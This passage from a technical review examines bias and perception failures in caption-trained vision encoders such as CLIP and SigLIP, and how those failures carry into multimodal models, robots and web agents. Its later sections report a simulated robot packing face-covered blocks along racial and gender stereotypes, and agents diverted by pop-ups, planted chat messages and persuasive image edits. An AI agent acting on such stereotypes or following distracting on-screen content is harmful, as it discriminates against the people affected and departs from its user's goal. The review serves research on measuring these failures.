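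The researchers conclude that larger models and datasets help with only two of the nine types. Their figures are slightly more encouraging, because SigLIP and the DFN model also improved on viewpoint, scoring 53.3% compared with 13.3% for CLIP. But each type has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by almost seven percentage points.

### Newer MMVP scores

*AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) ran the original MMVP questions on 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows some of the results as percentages, averaged over the nine question types.

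| Model | Single questions | Both questions in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 70.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 83.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 79.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.4 | 53.8 |
| Grok 4 | 60.8 | 39.7 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Every model did better than guessing, and the best came fairly close to human accuracy. Gemma 3 uses a SigLIP encoder and still got more than half of the pairs right, so a caption-trained encoder doesn't necessarily make a model fail this test. Position and counting remained the hardest types, with average pair scores of 52% and 56%.

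The ranking may be unreliable. Llama 3.2 is older than most of the models it beats, and MMVP had been public for some time, so some models may have been trained on its images or questions. Some question types also have very few pairs. Claude Sonnet 4's 11% on viewpoint is one pair out of nine. Researchers still use the test, as in *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), but scores from 2025 models are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

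These models differ in far more than their encoders. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, compared encoders within the LLaVA-1.5 design. The version with CLIP scored 57.7% on MMVP, SigLIP 43.3% and SigLIP 2 42.7%. They appear to have scored each question separately. If so, guessing would give 50%, and neither SigLIP version did better than that.

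This is the reverse of the direct test, where SigLIP scored about twice as high as CLIP. The direct test used the summary vector and the text encoder, neither of which a LLaVA model uses, so a gain on that test may not carry over to LLaVA. Nothing in the results suggests that replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 is enough to fix CLIP-blind pairs.

### Photographs by blind and low-vision people

Encoders trained on alt text do worse on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people than on ordinary web images. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 CLIP models on two collections of each. Accuracy averaged 15 percentage points lower on the blind and low-vision users' photographs, and the gap ranged from 6.7 points for the best model to 22.8 for the worst.

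Poor photographs are part of the problem. In one collection, poor lighting lowered accuracy by an average of 23 points, blur by 11, and an unusual viewpoint or a partly hidden object by 9 each. Someone who can't check the picture on the screen will take more photographs with these problems.

The objects in the photographs also matter. The researchers compared how well the model recognized common objects, such as keys, and objects that help blind people, such as guide canes and Braille displays. In each test, the model chose among 20 object names. The researchers then replaced the names with five example photographs of each object and matched each picture to the object whose examples had the average vector closest to the picture's own. This version didn't use the text encoder. The table shows the percentage of pictures identified correctly, for objects photographed alone and among other things.

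| Objects | Names, alone | Names, among other things | Examples, alone | Examples, among other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability aids and related objects | 41.8 | 25.8 | 86.2 | 54.5 |
| Other objects | 58.9 | 50.9 | 88.3 | 69.1 |

With examples, the gap for objects photographed alone shrank from 17 points to 2. The image vectors for these objects were already distinct, and the encoder mostly lacked the connection to their names. The examples probably showed the same physical items as the test pictures, which makes the task easier than recognising an unfamiliar cane. When the objects were photographed among other things, the gap stayed at about 15 points, even with 40 examples. If a small or unfamiliar aid is on a crowded table, the image vector may mostly reflect the more prominent objects.

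Captions rarely mention disability objects. The researchers found 70,939 mentions in LAION-2B's 2.3 billion captions, and report that captions in three large datasets mention these objects 16 to 17 times less often than other objects. That ratio is probably too high, because it compares the average number of mentions per search term. The researchers searched for about 15 terms per type of disability object but only two per type of other object, so uncommon synonyms pull down the average for disability objects. Counting mentions per type of object would give a ratio of roughly two to one.

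Models trained on more pairs were more accurate on both kinds of object, but the gap between the two stayed about the same. All 25 models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study does not show whether SigLIP 2 does any better.

Accuracy also depends on how people describe objects. Blind users often describe things by touch, as in "plastic cup", but captions mention colours about four times as often as materials. The models were 7 points more accurate when a label gave an object's colour than when it gave its material.

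Massiceti and colleagues also tested DALL-E 2, an image generator trained with a frozen CLIP encoder. It drew the requested object in 74 of 80 attempts for common objects but only 18 of 80 for disability objects. When asked for a guide cane, it drew things like walking sticks. Some of these errors may come from the generator's own training data.

### Region and income

MMVP can't show whose homes an encoder fails to recognise, because many of its pictures come from ImageNet, which is mostly Western. Dollar Street is better suited to this because it contains 38,479 photographs of household items and activities from 63 countries, along with each household's income.

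In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used Dollar Street to test CLIP ViT-B/32. If Dollar Street had 100 photographs of an item, they took the 100 images that CLIP placed nearest to the item's name and checked how many showed the item. CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest quarter of the collection, where households live on less than $200 a month. For toilet paper, it found 7% of the photographs from the poorest quarter and 87% of those from the richest. Seven of the ten countries with the worst results were low-income countries in Africa.

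Some of these misses reflect the labels more than the encoder's ability to recognize objects. Poorer households may use leaves, grass or newspaper as toilet paper, and a person shown a photograph of grass wouldn't call it toilet paper either. Nwatu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP should be expected to fail on such examples. But the encoder still associates "toilet paper" with a white roll by default, and a system that relies on that association will serve some homes much better than others.

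*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that the choice of captions contributes to the gap. It trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples each, changing only the data. One set contained only pairs with English captions, which is the usual practice. Another contained pairs from the whole world, with non-English captions machine-translated into English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each model.

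| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding an image's caption | 59.3 | 54.0 |

The English-only model confused Milad Tower in Iran with Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, it recognised 29.9% of items from households with less than $200 a month and 62.4% from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on worldwide data reduced the gap to 27.4 points. A developer relying on standard benchmarks would have chosen the English-only data, because the model trained on it scored higher on ImageNet and COCO.

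English-only filtering changed the visual features as well as the names. Pouget and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the image vectors to predict where a photograph came from, using a few examples per place. It did significantly better with vectors from the models trained on worldwide data. Models that started with English-only data still lagged on the culturally diverse tests after further training on worldwide data.

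Google's developers followed this advice for SigLIP 2 and mixed multilingual data into its training. According to *SigLIP 2* (2025), one mid-sized model's accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, but the gap between income groups narrowed only from 32.0 to 31.1 points. Across the eight pairs of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models with matching size and resolution, the gap narrowed by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The developers had much more success with gender bias, which they targeted directly by filtering the data to weaken associations between gender and unrelated things. The same mid-sized model's measured tendency to associate random objects with one gender fell from 35.5% to 7.3%.

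More recently, *STAMP* (2026) found a similar pattern in image models in general. It introduced a method for predicting how well models perform on unfamiliar images. The models that the method rated highest were more accurate for every income group in a set of 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, but the gains were largest for pictures from richer homes.

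## Whether encoder bias reaches a finished multimodal model's answers

An encoder's association bias matters to users only if it affects what the finished system does. When a pretrained model's bias carries over into a model built on it, researchers call this bias transfer. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether this happens with CLIP. One found that bias in the encoder's vectors closely predicts bias in search results. The other found no reliable link between an encoder's bias and the bias of a multimodal model built on it.

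### Bias in search results

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP and a later model, BLIP-2, on zero-shot retrieval, in which a model finds the texts closest to an image, or the images closest to a text, without further training. Ghate also led the comparison of 131 CLIP models described earlier.

One experiment gave each of 1,000 face images of Black women two scores. The first came from an embedding association test with 25 very positive and 25 very negative words, each placed in a sentence such as "This is the word happy". For the second, the model retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the image from a collection covering about 20,000 words, and the researchers averaged how positive people had rated the retrieved words. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two scores across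 the images.

The correlation averaged 0.83 across 114 analyses of this kind, which covered six groups defined by race and gender. Of these analyses, 42 were baselines, such as checking whether pictures of pleasant scenes retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 tested social bias in four experiments, whose average correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, so the baselines don't account for the high overall average.

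The correlations are high largely because both scores come from the same similarities. If an image's vector is closer to positive words than to negative ones, a search with that vector will usually return positive words. Ghate and colleagues argue that a high correlation isn't automatic, because it varies between groups. When they used phrases naming a group to search for images, BLIP-2's correlation was 0.86 for white women but only 0.51 for Asian men. Even so, retrieval has no later stage that could change the similarities.

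The correlations also compare images only within a group. If every image of a Black woman shifted equally towards negative words, the correlation would hardly change, so the figure of 0.83 doesn't measure how much of the gap between groups carries over.

### Ten encoders and one language model

Ramos and colleagues used a setup closer to the way developers build multimodal models. From the 29 OpenCLIP models they had compared, they chose ten with similar ImageNet accuracy (60% to 65%) but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-3, and trained only a two-layer connector, first on 558,000 captioned images and then on questions and instructions. They used the same training data and settings each time, so only the encoder differed.

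The researchers measured each encoder's bias with MaxSkew@k on face searches and with the caption-matching gap from their first experiment. For the finished models, they measured whether answers and captions were more accurate for some groups than for others. They also measured whether the models' answers and captions were more strongly associated with gender or skin tone than those written by people.

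None of the 28 correlations between encoder bias and finished-model bias was statistically significant, and most were weak. The strongest, at 0.61 (p = 0.06), linked an encoder's bias by ethnicity to the finished model's bias by skin tone. The direction of a gap didn't carry over reliably either, so a model whose encoder matched captions better for lighter-skinned people didn't necessarily answer questions about them better.

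Both studies can be right, because these multimodal models don't use the similarity between the encoder's image vectors and words. If CLIP places a picture of a woman close to "nurse", a search for "nurse" will tend to return it. A language model instead receives patch tokens transformed by a connector, which strengthens some features and weakens others. The tokens may indicate that the person is a woman, but what the model infers from this also depends on its own training.

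The studies also made different comparisons. Ghate and colleagues compared images within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compared encoders. If ten encoders are about equally biased, every finished model can inherit the bias without a correlation appearing between encoder bias and model bias across the ten.

### Whether the connector makes the models alike

Ramos and colleagues attribute their result to convergence. The language model is frozen, so each connector has to turn its encoder's vectors into a form that this language model can use. They argue that, with enough training, the multimodal models end up alike whichever encoder they started from.

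To test this, the researchers calculated the similarity between every pair of images in PHASE, their set of captioned photographs, for each model and compared the results across models. The average similarity between models was 0.940 for the original encoders and 0.994 after the connectors. They conclude that the encoder's original bias becomes largely irrelevant.

This increase may be weaker evidence than it looks. They appear to have compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is high for any two lists of positive numbers that vary little. If the numbers in both lists have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the lists are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity is

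$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

With invented values of $m=0.5$ and $s=0.12$, this is 0.946, and with $m=0.9$ and $s=0.08$, it is 0.992. A connector that simply made all images look more alike could therefore produce a similar increase, even if the models disagreed completely about which images resemble each other. An ordinary correlation between the lists would avoid this because it subtracts the mean first.

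The comparison also used one pooled vector per image, and patch tokens can differ even when the pooled vectors match.

Ten models can converge on the same biased behaviour, so even complete convergence wouldn't mean the bias had gone. A shared bias could come from Phi-3, from what the encoders have in common, or from the connectors' training data, which included captions from LAION and other web collections. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work on vision models in which a pretrained model's bias affected the finished model only when the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased.

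If the frozen language model causes the convergence, training it together with the connector, as in LLaVA-1.5, should weaken the effect. The researchers didn't test this.

### What ten related encoders can reveal

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. An experiment of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.5 about three times in ten, and one of 0.8 about eight times in ten. The strongest observed correlation, 0.61, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9. The results therefore count against strong transfer on all the measures, but they can't rule out moderate transfer.

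Measurement noise makes transfer even harder to detect. In Ramos and colleagues' first experiment, the ranking of encoders by bias changed from one kind of photograph to another. In this experiment, they measured some of the encoders' bias on portraits and the finished models' bias on everyday scenes from COCO. The correlation between the two could therefore be weak even if all of the bias transferred.

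A larger experiment of the same kind would still miss any bias that all the encoders share. Suppose encoder $i$ has a bias of $B+e_i$, where $B$ is common to all the encoders and $e_i$ is its own deviation. If the finished model inherits a fraction $t$ of this, plus unrelated variation $n_i$, its bias is

$$y_i=t(B+e_i)+n_i.$$

The expected correlation between encoder bias and finished-model bias is then

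$$\frac{t\,\sigma_e}{\sqrt{t^2\sigma_e^2+\sigma_n^2}},$$

where $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_n$ are the standard deviations of $e_i$ and $n_i$. The shared bias $B$ has dropped out. If $t=1$ and $\sigma_n$ is three times $\sigma_e$, the correlation is only 0.32, although every model inherits all of its encoder's bias.

The ten encoders' training data suggests that they share biases. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained the 29 encoders on LAION-2B, LAION-400M or an 80-million-pair subset of LAION-400M. Exactly ten of them fall within the accuracy range Ramos and colleagues used. Five of the ten were trained on the subset, three on the full LAION-400M and two on LAION-2B.

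The two larger datasets come from the same web archive and the same procedure. An encoder that Cherti and colleagues trained on 400 million random pairs from LAION-2B scored 63.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% for one trained on LAION-400M. Cherti and colleagues treat the datasets as samples of different sizes from the same distribution.

Eight of the ten encoders therefore learned from LAION-400M or part of it, and Girrbach and colleagues found that this dataset's captions predict many of CLIP's gender associations. A bias from those captions could reach all ten finished models without producing any of the 28 correlations. This is an inference from the training data, and none of these studies tested it. The encoders did differ in measured bias, so the experiment is still some evidence that those differences don't transfer strongly.

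### Changing only the face

Changing the image while keeping the model the same can reveal a shared bias. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. They used an image generator to edit each face into ten combinations of race and gender while keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They then tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B.

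When asked which of two versions of a photograph showed the higher earner, the models tended to choose men over women and often chose other groups over Black women. They tended to choose women when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Changing the face could also change the salary a model recommended for the same biography. These differences varied by model and occupation, and were largest for chief executives.

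The experiment isolates the effect of the face, but it doesn't show which component causes that effect. The answer can change only if the model detects something about the person's race or gender. An encoder without any stereotypes could supply that information, and the language model could then add the stereotype.

One result suggests that components after the vision encoder affect a model's answers. GPT-5 tended to choose the man as the more educated of two people, but it estimated higher education levels for women when it saw one photograph at a time. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-5 encodes images. If it encodes each image without access to the question, as LLaVA-1.5 does, the image vectors were the same in both tasks, and the reversal came from the rest of the model.

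### Text instead of images

Other researchers present the same scenario in words and in pictures, then compare a model's answers. *Melange* (2026) turned scenarios from BBQ, a text-only test of social bias, into images. Models' fairness scores fell by 0.291 on average when images replaced text. The models identified the people's attributes correctly 90% to 95% of the time, so poor perception doesn't explain the drop. They often chose an answer when they should have declined to, and about three quarters of their biased answers matched human stereotypes.

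*Edu-MMBias* (2026) found a similar difference in educational scenarios. Bias was negligible with text descriptions and rose sharply with images, especially for race, health and socioeconomic status. The paper attributes this to images bypassing safeguards that models learned from text. If so, the problem is a gap in alignment fine-tuning and could occur even with an unbiased encoder.

*VIGNETTE* (2025) compared Llama 3.2's choices with and without images to separate the vision encoder's role from the text decoder's. The model chose British, Scottish and Hispanic people more often with images, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people more often without them. However, the comparison shows the effect of adding an image, which is broader than the effect of the encoder's bias. The language model processes the input in both cases, and an image adds details such as clothes and surroundings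 that a written label leaves out.

### Changing one component

In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a change's effect passes through a particular component, to GLIP. This model locates objects in an image from a list of names and doesn't answer questions. For each object, they compared how often GLIP wrongly reported it in photographs of men and of women, then added up the differences. The total was 1.434 on COCO, compared with about 0.3 when they randomly split photographs of a single gender into two halves.

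Masking the people in the images lowered the total by 33%, while replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it by 15%. On a second dataset, the reductions were 13% and 6%. Applying the masking only to the image encoder's attention produced about 53% of the full masking effect. The researchers conclude that images contribute more to the bias than text does.

The comparison is uneven because masking a person removes clothes and posture as well as gender. GLIP's text was also just a list of object names, which Weng and colleagues acknowledge probably reduced the text's effect. The percentages aren't each component's share of the bias, since changing image and text together reduced bias by less than the sum of the two separate reductions. Most of the bias remained after masking, perhaps because men and women appear in different surroundings.

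In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP with PaliGemma 2, a Google model that combines a SigLIP encoder with a language model. They fine-tuned one component of each model at a time on celebrity photographs that contradict gender stereotypes, reasoning that the component whose training reduced bias most must have been the most biased. The table shows results for pictures of two people in different roles, where the model had to identify gender. The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

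| Part trained | CLIP accuracy (%) | CLIP gap | PaliGemma 2 accuracy (%) | PaliGemma 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 30 | 68 | 45 |
| Text only | 57 | 17 | 75 | 7 |
| Image only | 58 | 8 | 56 | 18 |
| Both | 63 | 7 | 81 | 10 |

CLIP's original gap may be overstated, because the separate accuracies reported for men (41%) and women (65%) differ by only 24 points.

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that CLIP's bias lies more in its image encoder and PaliGemma 2's more in its text component. But training one component can compensate for a bias that arose in another. PaliGemma 2's text component has five times as many parameters as its image encoder, which may make the output easier to correct there. Training only the image encoder also made PaliGemma 2 less accurate. On an easier test with one person per picture, it cut the gap from 33 points to 3, but the model then identified only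 42% of women and 39% of men correctly.

### Following an association through the layers

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, examined what happens between the image tokens and the answer. They generated pictures of workers in 15 occupations with no visible sign of gender, for example by hiding their faces or showing them in full protective gear. When they asked four models what the person was doing, three almost never mentioned gender. They then told the models to guess the person's gender. The table shows the percentage of guesses that were "male" for each model, alongside the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women.

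| Occupation | Women in workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The researchers also measured whether the image tokens were closer to male or female words at each layer of the language model. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the tokens leaned female in the middle layers, but this association dropped sharply near the output, and most of the model's guesses were "male". They found no occupation with the reverse pattern. The image tokens can therefore carry a stereotype while the model's answer follows a different default.

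To find out where the pattern came from, Marin-Llobet and colleagues examined a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning. It showed the same pattern in a milder form, which suggests that alignment fine-tuning strengthened the pattern but didn't create it. When they gave the model only occupation names, without images, female associations grew stronger in the late layers instead of collapsing.

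They conclude that the associations originate in the vision encoder. Their comparison shows that the collapse occurs only with image input, but it happens inside the language model, which learned to process image tokens during multimodal training. Keeping the language model and replacing the encoder would test this more directly.

The image tokens influence the answer. Adding a direction associated with women to the tokens in the middle layers could change a "male" guess to "female", while adding a comparable random vector did not. Pink scrubs also more than doubled the female association for nurses compared with blue ones. The encoder has to preserve the colour for this to happen, but the association between pink and women could come from either the encoder or the language model.

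Studies of other kinds of bias attribute less to the encoder. *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation* (2025) concludes that the encoder is an unlikely source of demographic bias in generated pictures, partly because the models follow prompts such as "Asian professor". But this doesn't show which people the models draw when a prompt names no group.

*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) studied models' tendency to rely on patterns in text instead of the image. Freezing the encoder while training LLaVA-NeXT made the model less capable overall but barely changed how this tendency developed. The experiment didn't measure social bias, but a model that ignores the image could give a stereotyped answer whichever encoder it has.

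None of these experiments pairs several encoders with several language models and measures social bias in every combination. Yang and colleagues tested 210 combinations, as described earlier, which shows that this design is practical with small models, but they measured only general performance. Including encoders trained without captions would help reveal any bias that all the caption-trained encoders share.

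## Effects on agents that act on what they see

A person can check a multimodal model's written answer before relying on it, but an agent often acts without anyone first reading a description of the scene. An error that a person might have caught can then lead directly to a wrong click, purchase or movement.

### From perception to action

If a glass stands at the edge of a table and the image vectors contain no usable information about it, a household robot can't plan to move it unless another sensor detects it. Nothing in the robot's plan will show that anything is missing. Processing the same image again won't help, so the robot has to get a different one, for example by moving its camera or zooming in.

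An association matters most when two options are otherwise close. Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, describe the probability that a model chooses image $a$ over image $b$ as

$$P(a \text{ over } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_a-U_b)}},$$

where $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the scores that the model implicitly gives the two images. If two job candidates are otherwise equal and an association adds 0.2 to one score, that candidate wins 55% of the time. An agent that always takes the higher-scoring option would choose the same candidate every time. Acting on a weak association can therefore produce a completely one-sided outcome.

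### A robot choosing between faces

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew et al., 2022) is the most direct test of a caption-trained encoder in an agent. It tested CLIPort, a published method for controlling a robot arm. CLIPort combines a frozen copy of OpenAI's CLIP with layers that learn from demonstrations where to grasp an object and where to release it. CLIPort's developers had trained it on ten simulated tabletop tasks.

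The researchers placed two blocks on a simulated table, each covered with a passport-style photograph. The two people pictured always differed in self-reported race, gender or both. The robot received an overhead colour and depth image and a command of the form "pack the [description] block in the brown box". The 62 descriptions included "person", colours, occupations, "criminal" and slurs. In each of the 1.3 million trials, the robot could take up to three actions.

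By the paper's rounded figures, the robot packed blocks with women's faces in 40% of runs and blocks with men's faces in 50%. The detailed results show gaps of roughly 4 to 9 percentage points between women and men of the same race. The robot packed blocks with Black women's faces least often, and the largest gap between any two groups was 11.7 points, between Black women and Asian men. It packed blocks with white men's and Asian men's faces about equally often.

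With so many trials, even small differences reach statistical significance, and 27 of the 28 comparisons between groups did. Hundt and colleagues count any significant difference as a stereotype, which seems too broad. A preference that holds across all commands, including colour names, could come simply from how clearly hair and skin show up from above.

Differences between commands are better evidence of an association, because the faces stay the same. The robot chose Black men's blocks about 10% more often for "criminal block" than for "person block", and Latino men's blocks about 10% more often for "janitor block". It was less likely to choose women for "doctor block" and more likely to choose Black and Latina women for "homemaker block". These rates are relative to the rate for white men under the same command, so part of an increase could come from the robot choosing white men's blocks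 less often.

In a third of the trials the robot packed neither block, which Hundt and colleagues count as a successful refusal. But they also say they know of no existing method that could refuse such commands outright, so the robot probably failed to find a match in these trials.

The experiment doesn't show whether the image encoder or the rest of the system caused the effect, because no comparison robot used a different encoder and the command passed through CLIP's text encoder. The link between faces and "criminal" probably came from CLIP, since a robot doesn't need that link to learn to pack objects. But it could lie in the image vectors, the text vectors or both. The experiment also tested only one method, in simulation, and later robot models are designed differently.

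### Encoders in later robot models

Many newer robot models are vision-language-action models, multimodal models that developers train further to output movements. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. The model passes each image through both SigLIP and DINOv2 and joins the two sets of patch vectors, because DINOv2 helps with spatial reasoning. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025), keeps both encoders. Another robot model, π0, builds on PaliGemma (Liu, Liang and colleagues, *RoboView-Bias*, 2025). PaliGemma has a SigLIP encoder. Through SigLIP, captions helped shape the starting weights of all three robot models, though the newest commercial robots may differ.

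Developers disagree about whether to freeze the encoder. Earlier work on multimodal models favoured freezing, but OpenVLA's developers found fine-tuning the encoder "crucial". They suggest that the original features may lack the fine spatial detail needed for precise control. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) raises the same concern about models such as SmolVLA, which keep the encoder frozen.

Some experiments isolate the effect of freezing the vision encoder. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compared two robot models built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B that differed only in whether the encoder was frozen, and freezing lowered the success rate in a simulator by 40%. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that the encoder limited robot control more than the language component did. Training the encoder on information relevant to control improved the robot's performance over the original encoder,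 even when the trained encoder was then frozen. Both results point to the encoder, because the rest of the system was equally trainable within each comparison.

Poor robot performance with a frozen vision encoder doesn't show that captions are at fault. When *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) froze DINOv2, which learns without captions, average success fell from 97.0% to 77.2%. A randomly initialised encoder trained on the robot tasks did about as well, at 78.1%. General-purpose visual features may be a poor fit for controlling a robot arm, whether or not they were learned from captions.

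*MAPS* (2025) reports the opposite result. Freezing DINOv2 and SigLIP generally improved performance in its tests, while freezing the language model reduced success to almost zero in one simulator. OpenVLA uses the same pair of encoders, so the choice of encoders doesn't explain the disagreement. The tests in *MAPS* included situations unlike the training data, where preserving general features may matter more. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) notes that full fine-tuning adapts a model to its robot but can erase general knowledge. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) uses one frozen copy of the encoder and one trainable copy to try to adapt the model while keeping that knowledge.

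All these experiments measure whether the robot completes its task. They don't show whether training on robot data changes what an encoder associates with people. Success at tabletop tasks also doesn't show how often a robot would overlook a danger in a home or on a road, although an encoder that loses the exact position of a cup might lose the position of a knife too.

### Colours, camera angles and words

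*RoboView-Bias* tested three robot systems on grasping simple objects in a simulator. It varied the object's colour or the camera's position and kept the task the same. π0 succeeded in 54% of attempts across 141 colours but only 30% across different camera positions. All three systems did better with strongly coloured objects, such as red ones, than with grey or white ones. Each system failed completely from some camera positions but did better from others than from the original one. Moving the camera can therefore make a task succeed, but the agent needs a way to tell when to move it.

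The researchers say the systems probably inherited the colour preference from their underlying vision models, but they didn't test this. π0 could instead have learned to do better with red objects from its training demonstrations, since the researchers give red as an example of a default colour and the demonstrations apparently didn't vary the colour.

Wording caused some of the problems in MOKA, another of the systems, in which a multimodal model plans the task in words and a separate detector finds the objects. The planner called the same block a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block" at different times, and the planner and detector sometimes interpreted colours differently. Adding a step that rewrote ambiguous instructions to fit the scene reduced MOKA's measured bias by 54.5% without changing the original encoders. The improvement was smaller for the other two systems. The study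 as a whole does not attribute the bias to the encoder or the language model, but the MOKA results show that an intermediate description can introduce errors.

A robot's language model can also cause it to discriminate, even without a vision encoder. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) described people to GPT-3.5 only in words, with no images, and measured the probability the model assigned to harmful robot actions. The probability was highest for descriptions such as "mute", "blind" and "paralyzed".

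### Choosing from pictures

Cherep and colleagues gave nine models pairs of photographs and told them to choose between the two different products, houses, job candidates or hotels shown. The models saw each pair in both orders. An image generator had edited some of the photographs to make them more appealing while keeping the main subject recognisable, and had revised them over several rounds using feedback from Gemini 3 Flash.

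The first edit raised the probability that a model chose a photograph by about 0.2 to 0.4. With the two better revision methods, later edits often added another 0.1 to 0.3. Successful edits put job candidates in business clothes, gave hotels warm lighting and plants, and showed products in everyday settings, sometimes with people using them. The edited images look like commercial photography, which is common in web image data. However, the study didn't test whether the models learned the preference from captions.

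People also preferred the edited photographs. In an experiment with 154 participants, the probability of choosing a photograph was about 0.3 for originals and 0.56 to 0.62 after the first edit. A shopping agent that picks a well-lit product may therefore be choosing what its user would choose. Some edits also added a good reason to choose, such as better furniture in a hotel. Because the models had only the pictures and instructions, the effect could be smaller when prices and reviews are available.

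This design shows that the image affects the choice, but not whether the effect comes from the encoder or the language model. The face-editing experiment by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, has the same limitation.

The design of *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) can separate more of the possible causes. Models choose a product from a picture of shop shelves, and then from a text list of the same products, which shows how much the picture contributes. Other versions mirror the shelves or turn them upside down while keeping the product labels upright, to test whether a preference depends on the product or its position. Like the comparison in *VIGNETTE*, though, the design can't isolate the encoder's effect.

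### Clicking on web pages

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and changed only how one item looked or where it appeared. Four agents scrolled through screenshots and clicked on an item, with 50 trials for each version of a page.

A coloured background raised an item's click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average. Larger items also attracted more clicks, and items further down the page attracted fewer. The agents had to scroll to reach the lower items, so some of the position effect could come from them choosing before they had scrolled far enough, rather than from failing to recognise the items.

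Blurring the product photograph rarely changed the click rate, but blurring the whole item, including its text, usually reduced clicks substantially. The agents seem to have relied mostly on the text. On pages like these, an encoder's ability to read may affect an agent's choice more than its associations with the photograph.

The researchers also checked whether the agent mentioned the item in its written reasoning. The table shows how often two of the agents mentioned and clicked the item, as percentages of trials averaged over the websites.

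| Item's position | OpenAI agent, mentioned | OpenAI agent, clicked | UI-TARS, mentioned | UI-TARS, clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 36.4 | 55.6 | 25.6 |
| Page header | 40.0 | 19.0 | 40.0 | 8.0 |
| Sidebar | 45.0 | 5.5 | 15.5 | 6.0 |

When the item was in the sidebar, OpenAI's agent mentioned it far more often than it clicked it. So in many trials the encoder had passed on enough information to identify the item, but the agent chose something else. UI-TARS, an open-weight agent, rarely mentioned the sidebar item. It may have missed the item, or its reasoning may have left the item out because it wasn't going to click it. Yu and colleagues didn't test the encoders separately, so the experiment overall doesn't show whether the effects came from the encoder or the rest of the agent.

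### Distracting content on screen

Prominent content can also distract an agent from its task when nobody intends harm. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 1,198 simulated screens with irrelevant pop-ups, false search results, unrelated products or chat messages suggesting another action. Given only the screenshot and the user's goal, the models followed the distraction in 7% to 28% of cases.

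The researchers then tested whether poor perception was to blame. They added a text list of the available actions to the pop-up screens, so the models no longer had to find the buttons themselves. In the table, an invalid answer is an action that wasn't available on the screen, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Distracted, screenshot only | Distracted, with list | Invalid, screenshot only | Invalid, with list |
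|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 26.0 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9 | 21.7 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-4v | 59.1 | 57.5 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 22.4 | 72.4 | 75.8 | 12.3 |

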